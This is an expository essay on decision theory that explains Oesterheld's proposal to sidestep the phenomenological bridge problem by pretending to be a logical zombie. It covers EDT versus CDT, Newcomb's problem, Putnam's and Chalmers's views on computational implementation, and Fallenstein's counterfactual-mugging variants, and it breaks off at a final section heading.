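# Logical zombies in decision theory: avoiding the bridge problem by pretending to be a fictional agent

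## Why must an agent find itself in its model of the world?

A logical zombie, or l-zombie, is a mind that some program would compute if anything ran it, though nothing ever does. Benja Fallenstein introduced the idea in 2014 to ask how one should reason and choose if one cannot rule out being such a mind. Caspar Oesterheld used it for a different purpose in *Naturalized induction* (2017). An agent that models the world in physical terms normally has to work out which parts of that world are itself. Oesterheld doubted that this question always has an answer, and proposed that the agent avoid it by pretending to be a fictional l-zombie.

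The proposal belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most examples in decision theory start with a person who already knows which chair she is sitting in and which hand is hers, so the difficulty behind the proposal is easy to miss.

### Good news and good effects

A utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. On the standard view, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

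That leaves open which probability to use. In Wolfgang Schwarz's course text *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a student wonders whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and in both cases she will have had more fun if she didn't study, so she shouldn't. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely either way. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't, and her utilities are 1 for a joyless pass, −8 for a joyless fail, 5 for a fun pass and −2 for a fun fail. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

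Everyone agrees that the odds have to vary with the act, but not on how. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent were to act that way. Schwarz illustrates the difference with a historical example. If Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, we infer that something stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, since we know he never did. But if Germany had had them, Hitler would probably have used them. In the first case we keep everything else we know and look for an explanation, while in the second we change one fact and work out what would have followed.

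Let w stand for a complete way the world might be, U(w) for its utility, o for everything the agent has observed, and a for an action. The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means a sum over all worlds w.

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(w | o, a) · U(w)

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(w | o, do(a)) · U(w)

The expression do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that one imagines setting the action to a from outside, without changing anything the action does not cause.

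The two formulas usually agree. The famous exception is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a black box and a transparent box with £1,000 in it. You may take only the black box or both boxes. A demon with an excellent record has already predicted your choice. She put £1,000,000 in the black box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

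Suppose that you are 95% confident of finding the million if you take one box and 5% confident if you take two, and that utility is just money. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, while taking both is worth only 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. Under CDT, you use the same probability p that the million is there for both options, because the contents of the black box are already settled and your choice cannot change them. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both is better by exactly £1,000, whatever p is.

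Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million. Defenders of two-boxing reply that a friend who had seen inside the black box and wanted you to do well would signal you to take both boxes, whether the black box was full or empty. They add that the people who left with £1,000 never had a chance to get the million. Schwarz describes the dispute as one between good news and good results. Taking one box is excellent news about what the demon did, but it doesn't cause the million to be in the box. Philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years without reaching agreement.

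Oesterheld rejects many of the usual criticisms of EDT. But the problem he raised in 2017 applies to both theories, because their formulas contain o and a without specifying where in a world the observation and action occur.

### A map without a red dot

A world model is a complete physical description of one way the world might be, for example where the particles are and what laws they follow. It doesn't mark which part of the world is the agent, just as a city map without a red dot doesn't show where you are standing. To work out how probable a world is given o and a, the agent has to check whether it observes o and does a in that world, so it first has to find itself there.

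Many formal theories of rational agents avoid this question by placing the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two players. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game through a screen, acts on it through a controller, and appears nowhere in it, so he never has to ask which object in it is him. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised learner that exchanges actions and observations with an environment from outside, is in the same position. Emmy is playing real life. She is made of the same sort of stuff as her surroundings, and her decision is one more fact about the world. Other things around her may also be running the same code. If a second robot has the same program and has had the same experiences, whether Emmy controls one robot or two depends on where she draws the boundary around herself.

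Learning about the world from Emmy's position is called naturalized induction. Oesterheld illustrates how it should work with a small, clear-cut example. An agent has five world models and gives each a prior probability of 1/5, which is its probability before the agent takes its observations into account. The worlds might be cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules. The agent then observes o. Worlds 1 and 2 contain no agents, world 3 contains no agent that observes o, and worlds 4 and 5 each contain exactly one agent that does.

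Updating means conditioning the prior on what one has observed. The probabilities of worlds 1, 2 and 3 drop to zero. Worlds 4 and 5 had 1/5 each, or 2/5 in total, so each rises to (1/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1/2. Suppose the one agent observing o in world 4 takes action a₁ and the one in world 5 takes action a₂. Then P(w₄ | o, a₁) = 1 and P(w₅ | o, a₂) = 1. If world 4 has the higher utility, an agent that follows EDT takes a₁. Taking a₁ is conclusive evidence that the starting grid is world 4's, since only there does an agent that observes o take a₁, but it doesn't change the starting grid.

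The arithmetic is trivial. The hard part is deciding whether a world "contains no agent that makes the observation o", and the example takes the answer as given. Part of the difficulty is how to count agents. If one world contains a thousand agents observing o and another contains only one, should the first be more probable? That question belongs to anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that one is an observer at all, and Oesterheld sets it aside. He asks the more basic question of what makes a physical system an agent observing o. Sometimes the answer seems easy. He remarks that a world containing only rocks contains no agents, though even this is disputed.

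### Colours and tiles

The agent's data and its world models are of different types. An observation is a number, a string of symbols or a patch of red, while the world model describes atoms, and no entry in a list of atomic positions reads "red". To compare the two, the agent needs a rule that translates between them. The writer Rob Bensinger named such a rule a phenomenological bridge, after phenomenology, the study of experience as it appears from the inside. A bridge hypothesis is a claim that links an agent's experiences or choices to particular physical processes in a world model, and the bridge problem is how to find the right bridge hypotheses. Oesterheld uses Bensinger's phrase for this problem, "building phenomenological bridges", and shortens it to BPB.

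Bensinger works through the problem with a toy agent called Cai, which receives a stream of colours, cyan (C), magenta (M) and yellow (Y), and has to predict what comes next. So far it has received CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY. Cai starts by assuming that the world is a three-by-three grid of tiles, each white, black or gray, and that Cai is the black tile in the middle. The four colours in each group come from the tiles to the south, west, north and east, in that order.

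In one hypothesis that fits the data, black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and gray tiles look magenta. Its laws of physics are complicated. Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white tile and a gray one turns black. A black tile between two white tiles turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

Another hypothesis is that neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades and nothing else ever changes. This physics is far simpler, but it needs a more complicated bridge, in which gray tiles look magenta from every direction except the north, where they look cyan. On the first hypothesis, the second cyan in the third group of colours, CYCM, comes from a northern tile that really was black, whereas on the second, the tile was gray and Cai saw it wrongly. Both hypotheses account for all sixteen colours, but they make different predictions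 about what the grid will do and what Cai will see next.

An agent can trade a simpler physics for a more complicated bridge, or a simpler bridge for a more complicated physics, and weighing the two badly leads to absurd conclusions. If the agent doesn't penalize complicated bridges at all, it can conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of the apricot's atoms to some elaborate experience. If it penalizes them too heavily, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own sensations, because that world needs almost no bridge. The data alone will not determine how to weigh one kind of complexity against the other.

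Bensinger objects to writing the bridge into the agent as an axiom. Programmers don't know the correct bridge with certainty, and a machine that cannot revise a wrong one will keep reasoning from it, even after someone changes its hardware. An agent that inspects its own hardware still needs a bridge. If an AI put its transistors under a microscope and found that each is always in one of two voltage states, it would still need a rule that matches those voltages to the 1 and 0 it knows from the inside.

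In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger doubts that even a cleverer agent could manage without a bridge. To learn, an agent needs new observations, or it has only fixed memories, and it needs hypotheses for those observations to revise, or it has no expectations. If Cai had both but no bridge, it would collect observations of colours and never use them. The only possible exception Bensinger knew of was updateless decision theory, whose agents do not revise their hypotheses, but he admitted that he did not understand it well enough to say whether it worked.

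Cai's bridges run from tiles to sensations. The other direction matters just as much for a theory of choice, because an agent has to know which events in the world are its own decisions. It must pick out its instantiations, the processes in its world model that count as running its algorithm.

### What a rock computes

Bensinger treats bridges as hypotheses that are true or false and that evidence can support. Oesterheld doubts that a statement of the form "this physical process implements that algorithm" can be objectively true or false, mainly because there seems to be no way to test it. Two people might agree on the position of every atom in a box and still disagree about whether the box is running a certain program, and it is unclear what further measurement could show one of them to be wrong.

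Philosophers had worried about this for decades, mostly because they wanted to know whether minds are a kind of computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* starts from the simplest account, on which a physical system performs a computation if one can map its physical states onto the states of the computation so that the two change in step. A rock in the morning sun warms from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 onto 0, and T+1 and T+3 onto 1, the rock has gone through 0101, so on this account it implements a circuit that keeps flipping its own output.

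In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam turned the trick into a general proof, which Chalmers (1996) analyzes step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the successor of each. Putnam's example has two states and alternates between them, giving the sequence ABABABA. He considers any ordinary object between 12:00 and 12:07 and divides the time into seven one-minute stages. He argues that the object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from outside is always altering it slightly. Its physical states in the first minute, s₁, therefore differ from those in the second, s₂, and so on up to s₇. He then defines a physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", so the object goes through abababa. If a is mapped onto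 A and b onto B, the object has implemented the automaton. The same argument works for any ordinary object and any automaton that takes no input, so every ordinary object implements every such automaton. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument, claiming that under a suitable interpretation his wall was running the word processor WordStar.

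If Putnam is right, an agent could hardly use its observations to find itself. In the example of the five worlds, the agent ruled out three because nobody in them observed o. But any world with a rock in it would have some mapping under which the rock goes through the steps of an agent observing o, so the agent could rule out only worlds with hardly anything in them.

Chalmers answers that Putnam's rock matches only one run of the automaton. A system implements the automaton's table only if it would go from state a to state b however it had reached a. The rock went from a to b once, but a passing cloud could have sent it to a different state. The table may also contain states that never came up on this run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

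Chalmers then undermines his own first answer. He considers an object with a clock, meaning any part that steps reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in whatever position it is put. The clock readings with the dial at 1 stand for the states that came up on the run. The readings with the dial at 2 stand for a sequence starting from a state that did not come up, and further dial positions cover any states that remain. All the conditionals then hold. Clocks and dials are common (a mark on a rock will serve as a dial), so nearly everything does implement every automaton without input. Chalmers thinks it follows that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because their states only follow one another in a line.

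Letting the automaton take input only partly solves the problem. Suppose one machine answers 0 to every number, and another works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 anyway. With a dial and a record of all its inputs added, the first machine meets the formal conditions for implementing the second. Chalmers calls this quite counterintuitive. He proposes instead an automaton whose state is a list of separate components, each located in its own region of the physical system and each changing in response to the others as the table requires. A system that uses an arbitrary mapping to fake such an automaton, even one with just three components, has to triple in size at every step. After a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, which is impossible for a rock.

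He admits two problems. The impossibly large impostors still technically satisfy his definition of implementation, and the requirement for separate regions seems too strict for ordinary computers, which move data around in memory as space allows. Others have since tightened the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 proposal by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini, in which a physical state can stand for a computational state only if knowing either one tells you exactly as much about the course of the computation as knowing the other. The warming rock fails this test because you can work out how far along the sequence it is from its exact temperature, but not from the 0 that the temperature is supposed to stand for.

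This answers Putnam well but Oesterheld only partly. Given a definition like Chalmers's, one can test whether a box satisfies it by poking the box and watching what it does next, so "There is no way of testing" is too strong. But no experiment shows that this definition, rather than a looser or stricter one, is the right one for deciding what counts as *me*. Chalmers himself holds that a brain implements many automata at once, at different levels of detail, and that which of them we talk about may depend on our purposes. Two similar people will share the coarse automata and differ in the fine ones. Whether an agent counts the person in the next room as another instance of itself therefore depends on the level of detail it chooses, and physics does not determine that choice.

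Oesterheld considers a more practical criterion, on which a process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. He thinks this is on the right track but inadequate as a bridge. Merge sort and insertion sort, two standard procedures for putting a list in order, return the same result for every list but work in completely different ways. If there is anything it is like to be a sorting procedure, it presumably differs between the two. (The machine that tests for primes and the one that just answers 0 are another such pair.) Correlation is also not a single number that one could read as the probability of being somebody.

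A reader argued in the comments on the post that if there is no fact about which algorithms exist in the world, then there is no fact about which agents exist, and hence no objectively correct decision theory. Oesterheld agreed that some relativism follows. He suggested that decision theories may be like priors, axioms and goals, which we use to justify other things but cannot justify. The reader objected that a starting point can be correct even if no one can prove it.

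### Two buttons

This matters for decision theory because an agent's choices can depend on the bridge, as they do in two problems Oesterheld devised.

In the first, One Button Per Agent, two similar agents with the same utility function sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Pressing agent 1's button creates 1 unit of utility, and pressing agent 2's creates −50. Agent 1 is definitely one of your instantiations. Do you press the button in your room?

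Under CDT, if agent 2 does not count as you, then you are agent 1. Pressing adds 1 and has no effect on what agent 2 does, so you press. If agent 2 does count as you, you can't tell which room you are in. If you give each room an even chance, pressing has an expected effect of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−50) = −24.5, so you don't press. The rooms, buttons and payoffs are the same in both cases, so the change in your decision comes only from the change in the bridge.

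EDT is steadier here because it relies only on the correlation between the agents' choices, so it doesn't matter whether agent 2 is "really" you. The agents are similar enough that if you press, agent 2 very probably presses too, and the total is 1 − 50 = −49. If you don't press, she very probably doesn't either, and the total is 0, so you refrain. The correlation need not be strong. If the other agent matches your choice with probability r, pressing is worth 1 − 50r and refraining is worth −50(1 − r), so refraining is better when r exceeds 0.51.

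Oesterheld observes that this is essentially Newcomb's problem. If the demon predicts your choice by running a simulation of you, you might be the simulation. Taking both boxes gains a thousand if you are the real chooser and costs a million if you are the simulated one. If you follow CDT, care about the real payout and think the two possibilities are equally likely, you will therefore take one box. This reasoning depends on your thinking that a simulation could be you.

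The bridge problem affects EDT as well as CDT, as One Button Per World shows. There are two possible worlds with equal prior probability, and only one of them is actual. Each contains an agent in a room with a button, and again the two agents are similar and share a utility function. The button in world 1 creates 1 unit of utility, and the button in world 2 creates −50. You know that the agent in world 1 is an instantiation of you.

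If the agent in world 2 is not you, then nobody in world 2 is having your experiences. You are having them, so world 2 is not actual, for the same reason that the first three worlds were ruled out in the earlier example. World 1 gets probability 1, and pressing is worth +1. If the agent in world 2 is also you, your experiences fit both worlds equally, each keeps its probability of 1/2, and pressing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−50) = −24.5. EDT and CDT agree at every step, and under both, whether you should press depends on the bridge. Correlation doesn't help this time, because an agent that has ruled out a world ignores what anyone there would do.

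The table gives the value of pressing compared with not pressing. The EDT values assume perfect correlation between the agents, and the CDT values assume even odds on which room the agent is in when that is uncertain.

| Problem | Does the second agent count as you? | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent | No | −49: don't press | +1: press |
| One Button Per Agent | Yes | −49: don't press | −24.5: don't press |
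| One Button Per World | No | +1: press | +1: press |
| One Button Per World | Yes | −24.5: don't press | −24.5: don't press |

Being uncertain about the bridge doesn't avoid the problem. Let b be your credence that the agent in world 2 counts as you. World 2 then enters the sum with a weight of ½ × b, against ½ for world 1, so pressing is worthwhile only if 1 is greater than 50b, which means that b must be below 2%. You therefore need a fairly exact opinion on whether some other physical process is an instance of you. If Oesterheld is right that there is no fact of the matter, b is a credence in a statement that is neither true nor false, and studying the second agent can't bring b closer to a correct value.

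Some researchers have kept trying to build the bridge. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, for example, uses a mathematical rule to determine which computations a physical world executes. Oesterheld instead looked for a way to choose without a bridge. The sums above need one because the agent excludes every world in which it cannot find itself. If it could count on being somewhere in every world, it would have no reason to exclude any, and Oesterheld uses the l-zombie to provide that guarantee.

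## What is a logical zombie?

Oesterheld borrowed the l-zombie from an essay that Benja Fallenstein posted online in February 2014. Fallenstein worked on decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that neither of the two standard forms of decision theory describes an ideal that a machine could usefully approximate, but the 2014 essay is mostly about people.

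### A mind that nobody runs

The name is a play on the philosophical zombie, or p-zombie. In *Zombies on the Web*, Chalmers describes a creature physically identical to a normal human being but without any conscious experience. It walks, talks and complains of headaches like anyone else. Chalmers traces the first long discussion under that name to a 1974 paper by Robert Kirk. Most people doubt that such creatures could exist in our world, but many philosophers think the idea contains no contradiction. If they are right, the physical facts alone do not determine who is conscious, and Chalmers uses this to argue against materialism, the view that everything is physical.

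Fallenstein took the "p" in "p-zombie" to mean "physical" and replaced it with an "l" for "logical". An l-zombie is a human being who could have existed but doesn't. More exactly, it is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) that would compute a person's thoughts and interactions with a simulated environment if anybody ever ran it. The computation would include the person saying "I think, therefore I am", but nobody runs it, so the l-zombie isn't conscious. If it were conscious anyway, it would not be an l-zombie by this definition.

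A p-zombie has a body and acts in the world, lacking only experience. An l-zombie has no body and does nothing, and exists in roughly the way that an unplayed chess game exists. Both ideas assume that ordinary physical or computable processes explain everything a person says and does, but that consciousness requires something more. For the p-zombie this is something beyond the physics, and for the l-zombie it is the physical running of the program. Fallenstein was uneasy about this, and questioned why consciousness should also require what Fallenstein called "magical reality fluid" if the mathematics already accounts for a person saying "I think, therefore I am". The word "zombie" was meant as a reminder of that discomfort.

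Nobody needs to have written the program, either. One reader asked whether a simulated human becomes an l-zombie when the programmer finishes the code or when she decides to write it. Fallenstein answered that every program someone could in principle write already counts, because programs exist as mathematical objects, as numbers do. But Fallenstein had no rule for what counts as running a program, that is, for telling whether a given mind's experiences occur inside a physical system, and called this a weak point of the view. This is the same bridge problem that Oesterheld used l-zombies to avoid three years later.

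Fallenstein thought there are probably no l-zombies, because the universe is probably big enough to run every possible human mind somewhere, but wasn't certain enough to ignore them.

### I think, therefore I am

If only some possible people physically exist, and only those people are conscious, can you conclude from your own experience that you are one of them?

If anyone ran an l-zombie's program, it would also conclude "I have conscious experiences, so clearly I can't be an l-zombie". Reaching that conclusion therefore doesn't seem to separate you from the l-zombies, even though the inference looks as safe as any.

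If you are not allowed to update on your experience, you should conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie. Even if it took only a thousand yes-or-no facts to specify what a person is experiencing at some moment, which is surely far too few, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible experiences, or about 10³⁰¹. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Unless the whole universe is inconceivably larger than the part we can see, almost all possible experiences belong to l-zombies.

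Fallenstein had several replies to the objection that the world around you seems to run on simple laws and so deserves a high prior. Physicists haven't found the exact laws yet. You also rely on your memory for the evidence that simple laws exist, and one of the possible programs starts in a state where you remember that evidence falsely. The most serious problem is that even if the laws are simple, you would need to know that running them would produce *you*. Fallenstein's follow-up post illustrated this with a world where someone interfered with the Earth's history only to stop orchids from evolving. The people there would do the same experiments as we do, find the same simple laws, and wrongly assume that those laws, left to run, would produce them. The laws would actually produce us, in a world with orchids. Your only reason for thinking that you aren't in the same position as those people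 is that you exist, and you weren't allowed to use that as evidence.

Fallenstein did not want to accept this and found a way to avoid it by considering what happens if everybody reasons alike. If you update on your experience, your l-zombie counterparts do too. A great many l-zombies then wrongly conclude that they exist, while the people who physically exist correctly conclude the same. Since nobody experiences the l-zombies' thoughts, every conclusion that anyone actually experiences is true. Forbidding the inference would be much worse, because all the real people would then believe that they are probably not real.

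On these grounds, Fallenstein provisionally endorsed "I think, therefore I am", but only for a small universe, in which most possible people never exist. The endorsement doesn't rule out that you are living in a simulation.

This is an odd way to justify a belief. Evidence normally supports a belief by being more likely if the belief is true. Instead of giving such evidence, Fallenstein argues that nobody suffers if the belief is false. The argument works only if l-zombies' mistakes are harmless. That is usually a safe assumption about both their beliefs and their actions, because what an l-zombie would do makes no difference to the real world. Fallenstein's main exception is a case in which someone predicts what the l-zombie would do and acts on the prediction.

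### Omega's coin

The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a very reliable and completely honest predictor, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails.

Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply costs you $100. Nesov closed the obvious loopholes. You will never meet Omega again, you had no chance to bind yourself in advance because you hadn't heard of the game, and no parallel branch of the universe contains a copy of you collecting the money. (The idea is a little older than Nesov's post. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described a similar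 case of Korff's in 2007.)

One reader defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega apologizes and says it would have given you $10,000, but it worked out that you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Another reader invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If p is the chance that you meet No-mega instead of Omega, paying Omega is the better policy when 4,950 × (1 − p) > 10,000 × p, which means p is below about 33%. The No-mega example is a fair warning against paying anyone who tells you a story like this, but it doesn't settle what to do in Nesov's problem, which stipulates that the being in front of you is Omega and includes no No-mega.

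Fallenstein raised the stakes, partly because of a suspicion that people think differently about $100 than about something important. This time the coin had only a 1/1000 chance of landing heads. Omega tells you that it landed heads and offers you a choice. Under (A), Omega creates a Friendly AI, meaning one that secures a good future for humanity. Under (B), Omega destroys humanity. Before the toss, Omega predicted what you would choose if the coin landed heads. If it had landed tails, Omega would have created the Friendly AI after predicting (B) and destroyed humanity after predicting (A).

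| What you would choose on hearing "heads" | Coin falls heads (1/1000) | Coin falls tails (999/1000) | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Survival | Extinction | 1/1000 |
| (B) | Extinction | Survival | 999/1000 |

If you update on what Omega has told you, only the column for heads matters, and (A) is obviously right. If you judge by the prior, (B) is better by a factor of 999. If you expected to face this choice tomorrow, you would want to become someone who picks (B) today, before the choice arrives.

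Fallenstein's *SUDT* (2014) puts the second calculation into a formula. The letters stand for "simple updateless decision theory", where "updateless" means choosing what is best by the prior without first updating on one's observations. Fallenstein intended it as a toy version of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. You choose a policy π, which is a plan that assigns an action to every situation in which you might have to decide:

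EU(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π)

P(w) is the prior probability of world w, and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if you follow π. If survival counts as 1 and extinction as 0, then (A) is worth 1/1000 × 1 + 999/1000 × 0 = 0.001, and (B) is worth 1/1000 × 0 + 999/1000 × 1 = 0.999.

Fallenstein noticed that, with the problem written this way, it is hard to see why anyone would choose (A). The formula leaves out the fact that Omega only asks you if the coin falls heads. Someone who finds (A) attractive will want to know why she should still care about tails when she has just heard that it didn't happen, and Fallenstein used the l-zombie to answer her. If the coin falls tails, nobody hears Omega say "heads", so the version of you that hears it is an l-zombie. But Omega has predicted what that l-zombie would choose, and humanity's survival depends on the prediction. Your mind, considered as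 a mathematical process, is the same in both cases and has no evidence about which one is real. It has to give a single answer, which takes effect in both. The argument for updating was that an l-zombie can wrongly conclude "I am experiencing this, so the coin fell heads" without any consequences, but here that mistake has serious ones.

*SUDT* gives another problem in which the argument works without a predictor. Omega puts you and 999,999 other people, all of whom reason as you do, in separate rooms and tosses the same biased coin. If it falls heads, Omega asks everyone to choose between (H) and (T). If it falls tails, Omega asks one person picked at random. Humanity survives if the coin falls heads and everyone says (H), or if it falls tails and the one person says (T). Suppose Omega asks you. This was certain to happen on heads but had only a one-in-a-million chance on tails, so the odds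 are now about 1,000 to 1 that the coin fell heads, and (H) looks right. But if everyone reasons like this, humanity survives only if the coin falls heads, which has probability 1/1000. If everyone says (T), humanity survives with probability 999/1000. When the coin falls tails and Omega asks somebody else, the version of you that hears the question is an l-zombie. The person Omega does ask reasons as your l-zombie would and gives the same answer.

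A reader of *SUDT* pointed out that this assumes you care about worlds you aren't in. Someone who only wants to live through a good future herself, and gives no weight to worlds where she doesn't exist, will choose (A), and the formula gives her no reason to choose otherwise. Fallenstein agreed that a decision theory shouldn't tell people what to value, but doubted that many people have such values. Fallenstein considered the case of learning that you really are an l-zombie whose choice still decides what happens to everyone else, and reacted, "I definitely don't completely stop caring." Dai was less sure that this answers the objection. Ordinary selfish people seem to care more about themselves than about an exact copy, and he thought it hard to argue that the updateless answer must be correct until someone understands whether that kind of selfishness is a mistake.

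### A coin from a million years ago

Four years earlier, in 2010, Fallenstein agreed that you should choose (B) in problems like Omega's, but only because you would have wanted to make yourself into a (B)-chooser beforehand. On that earlier view, you have no reason to choose (B) if there never was a suitable "beforehand".

Wei Dai's *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010) prompted the idea of a logical zombie. The Great Filter is Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops most life from developing into a civilization that spreads through space. Dai imagined Omega handing you a button. A million years ago, Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system, predicted whether you would press the button, and tossed a coin. On tails, it did nothing more. On heads, it set the device to destroy the Earth right then if it predicted that you wouldn't press, or right after you press if it predicted that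 you would. The Earth has an even chance of destruction either way, but if you are someone who presses, any destruction comes a million years later. Dai therefore thought you should press.

Fallenstein objected that if you are standing in front of the button, you know that Omega didn't destroy the Earth a million years ago, so you have no reason to risk the planet now for the sake of a past that didn't happen. A reader replied in the discussion that Omega's model of you would also "know" that the Earth was still there, since an abstract decision process can't directly tell whether anything real is running it. Fallenstein wasn't persuaded at the time.

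The 2014 essay recasts the 2010 argument with the Friendly AI. Omega says it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned Alpha Centauri purple if the coin had fallen tails. You have always known that Alpha Centauri isn't purple, so you couldn't have gained anything at any point in your life by turning yourself into someone who chooses (B). On the 2010 view, you should therefore choose (A).

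By 2014 Fallenstein had come to think that this argument assumes too much, because it assumes that you know you aren't an l-zombie. If the coin had fallen tails, everyone would have grown up with a purple star in the sky, and nobody with your memories would ever have lived. But the program that computes you would still exist as a piece of mathematics, and Omega's prediction would still have been about what it does. So you can't reason from "I think" to "I am", from there to "the coin fell heads", and from there to (A). Fallenstein now thought that (B) was most likely right even in this case. A later post makes the same point with a green sky in place of the purple star. You have seen a blue sky every day of your life, and you should still pay. (Part of the change of mind had another cause, which was the trouble that updating runs into when your choice affects whether you exist.)

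Fallenstein did not think you should feel cheerful about choosing (B), even though you have probably just saved humanity. If the coin fell heads, a real, conscious person is feeling cheerful while humanity is about to die. If it fell tails, humanity is safe, but the cheerfulness belongs to an l-zombie, so nobody feels it. The cheerfulness does no good in either case, so Fallenstein's advice is to choose (B) and "to be deeply sad about it."

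The advice follows from the rest of the essay, though it sounds perverse. Beliefs and moods matter where somebody has them, so yours should suit the people who exist, and everyone who hears Omega say "heads" lives in a world where the coin fell heads. A choice, however, matters wherever it has effects, even in worlds where nobody makes it. Fallenstein therefore updated when forming a picture of the world but not when deciding what to do. This distinction also explains Fallenstein's remaining disagreement with Dai, who had argued that evidence of a Great Filter still ahead of us isn't bad news because we would choose a late filter over an early one. Fallenstein now accepted the choice but still refused to be pleased by the news. One reader objected that anyone who has made a good moral choice and saved humanity should be happy about it.

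### Does a program that nobody runs have an output?

The longest argument in the comments began with a one-line objection that for l-zombies to do anything, someone has to run them, "whereupon they stop being l-zombies". This raises the question of how Omega can find out what an l-zombie would choose without running it.

Fallenstein replied that Omega could use other information. Anyone who has read the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's online comments can be fairly sure that he would pay in the counterfactual mugging, even if he never faces it. Nobody ran a Yudkowsky who was facing Omega, although somebody did run the one who wrote those comments.

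A second reader, who posted as ThisSpaceAvailable, wasn't satisfied and responded with a story. Alice sees Bob's computer handle a JavaScript program correctly and assumes that he has installed an interpreter, the software that runs such programs. Bob says he hasn't, because his software never runs anything and only works out what the output would be if the program were run. Alice would reasonably think Bob was insane. ThisSpaceAvailable concluded that making a detailed enough prediction is the same as running the program.

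Other readers answered that most predictions are nothing like that detailed. If you have seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200, you can guess that it will turn 10,000 into 20,000 without knowing how it works. You can also read a program that launches nuclear missiles and see what it would do, and no missiles fly. (Somebody replied that they fly in your imagination.)

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, argued that a decision procedure has an output even if nobody ever runs it, just as pi has a googolth digit (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) even if nobody ever calculates it. We just don't know what the output is. ThisSpaceAvailable answered that calculating pi doesn't change pi, whereas a program that nobody has run has never output anything. Another reader compared such a program to a pocket calculator that nobody ever switches on, which will never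 display the sum of 6 and 9. Ilya Shpitser, who works on causal inference, thought there was nothing mysterious about the output of a program that nobody runs, which is what statisticians call a potential outcome. They have been asking for almost a century what a plot of land would have yielded with a different fertilizer, and the question makes sense even though nobody used that fertilizer on that plot.

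Much of this dispute is about the word "output", which can mean an event, such as a display lighting up, or the value that a program assigns to an input. The calculator in the drawer has never displayed 15, but its design determines that it would. Garrabrant and the reader with the calculator soon found that they agreed on this. Fallenstein needs only the value for the argument about choosing (B), because Omega predicts the value.

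The argument about belief has a more serious problem. ThisSpaceAvailable pointed out that no program is ever wrong when it thinks "I can't be an l-zombie". A program can think this only if somebody runs it, and then the thought is true. Fallenstein had taken the thought from a situation in which the program runs and checked it against one in which it doesn't. The objection seems right, and it means that l-zombies never have the false beliefs Fallenstein worked to excuse. It hardly threatens the conclusion that real people may trust their experience, but it makes the puzzle look less deep.

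The remaining question is whether Omega can predict you without running you. A reader argued in 2010 that for any shortcut, one can build a mind it always gets wrong, presumably one that works out the shortcut's prediction and does the opposite. So perhaps only a full simulation is perfectly reliable. But Omega doesn't have to be perfectly reliable in the problem with the Friendly AI. Suppose Omega's prediction is right with probability q whatever you choose. If you choose (B), humanity survives with probability 0.999q. If you choose (A), it survives with probability 0.001 + 0.999(1 − q). (B) is better whenever q is above roughly 50.05%, so Omega would only have to do slightly better than guessing, and people often predict each other more accurately than that.

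If Omega does have to run you to make its prediction, the example no longer involves an l-zombie, but (B) is still the right choice. Omega makes its prediction before the toss, so the simulated you also hears that the coin fell heads, and you can no longer conclude from hearing this that the coin really did.

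## How does an agent choose by pretending to be a logical zombie?

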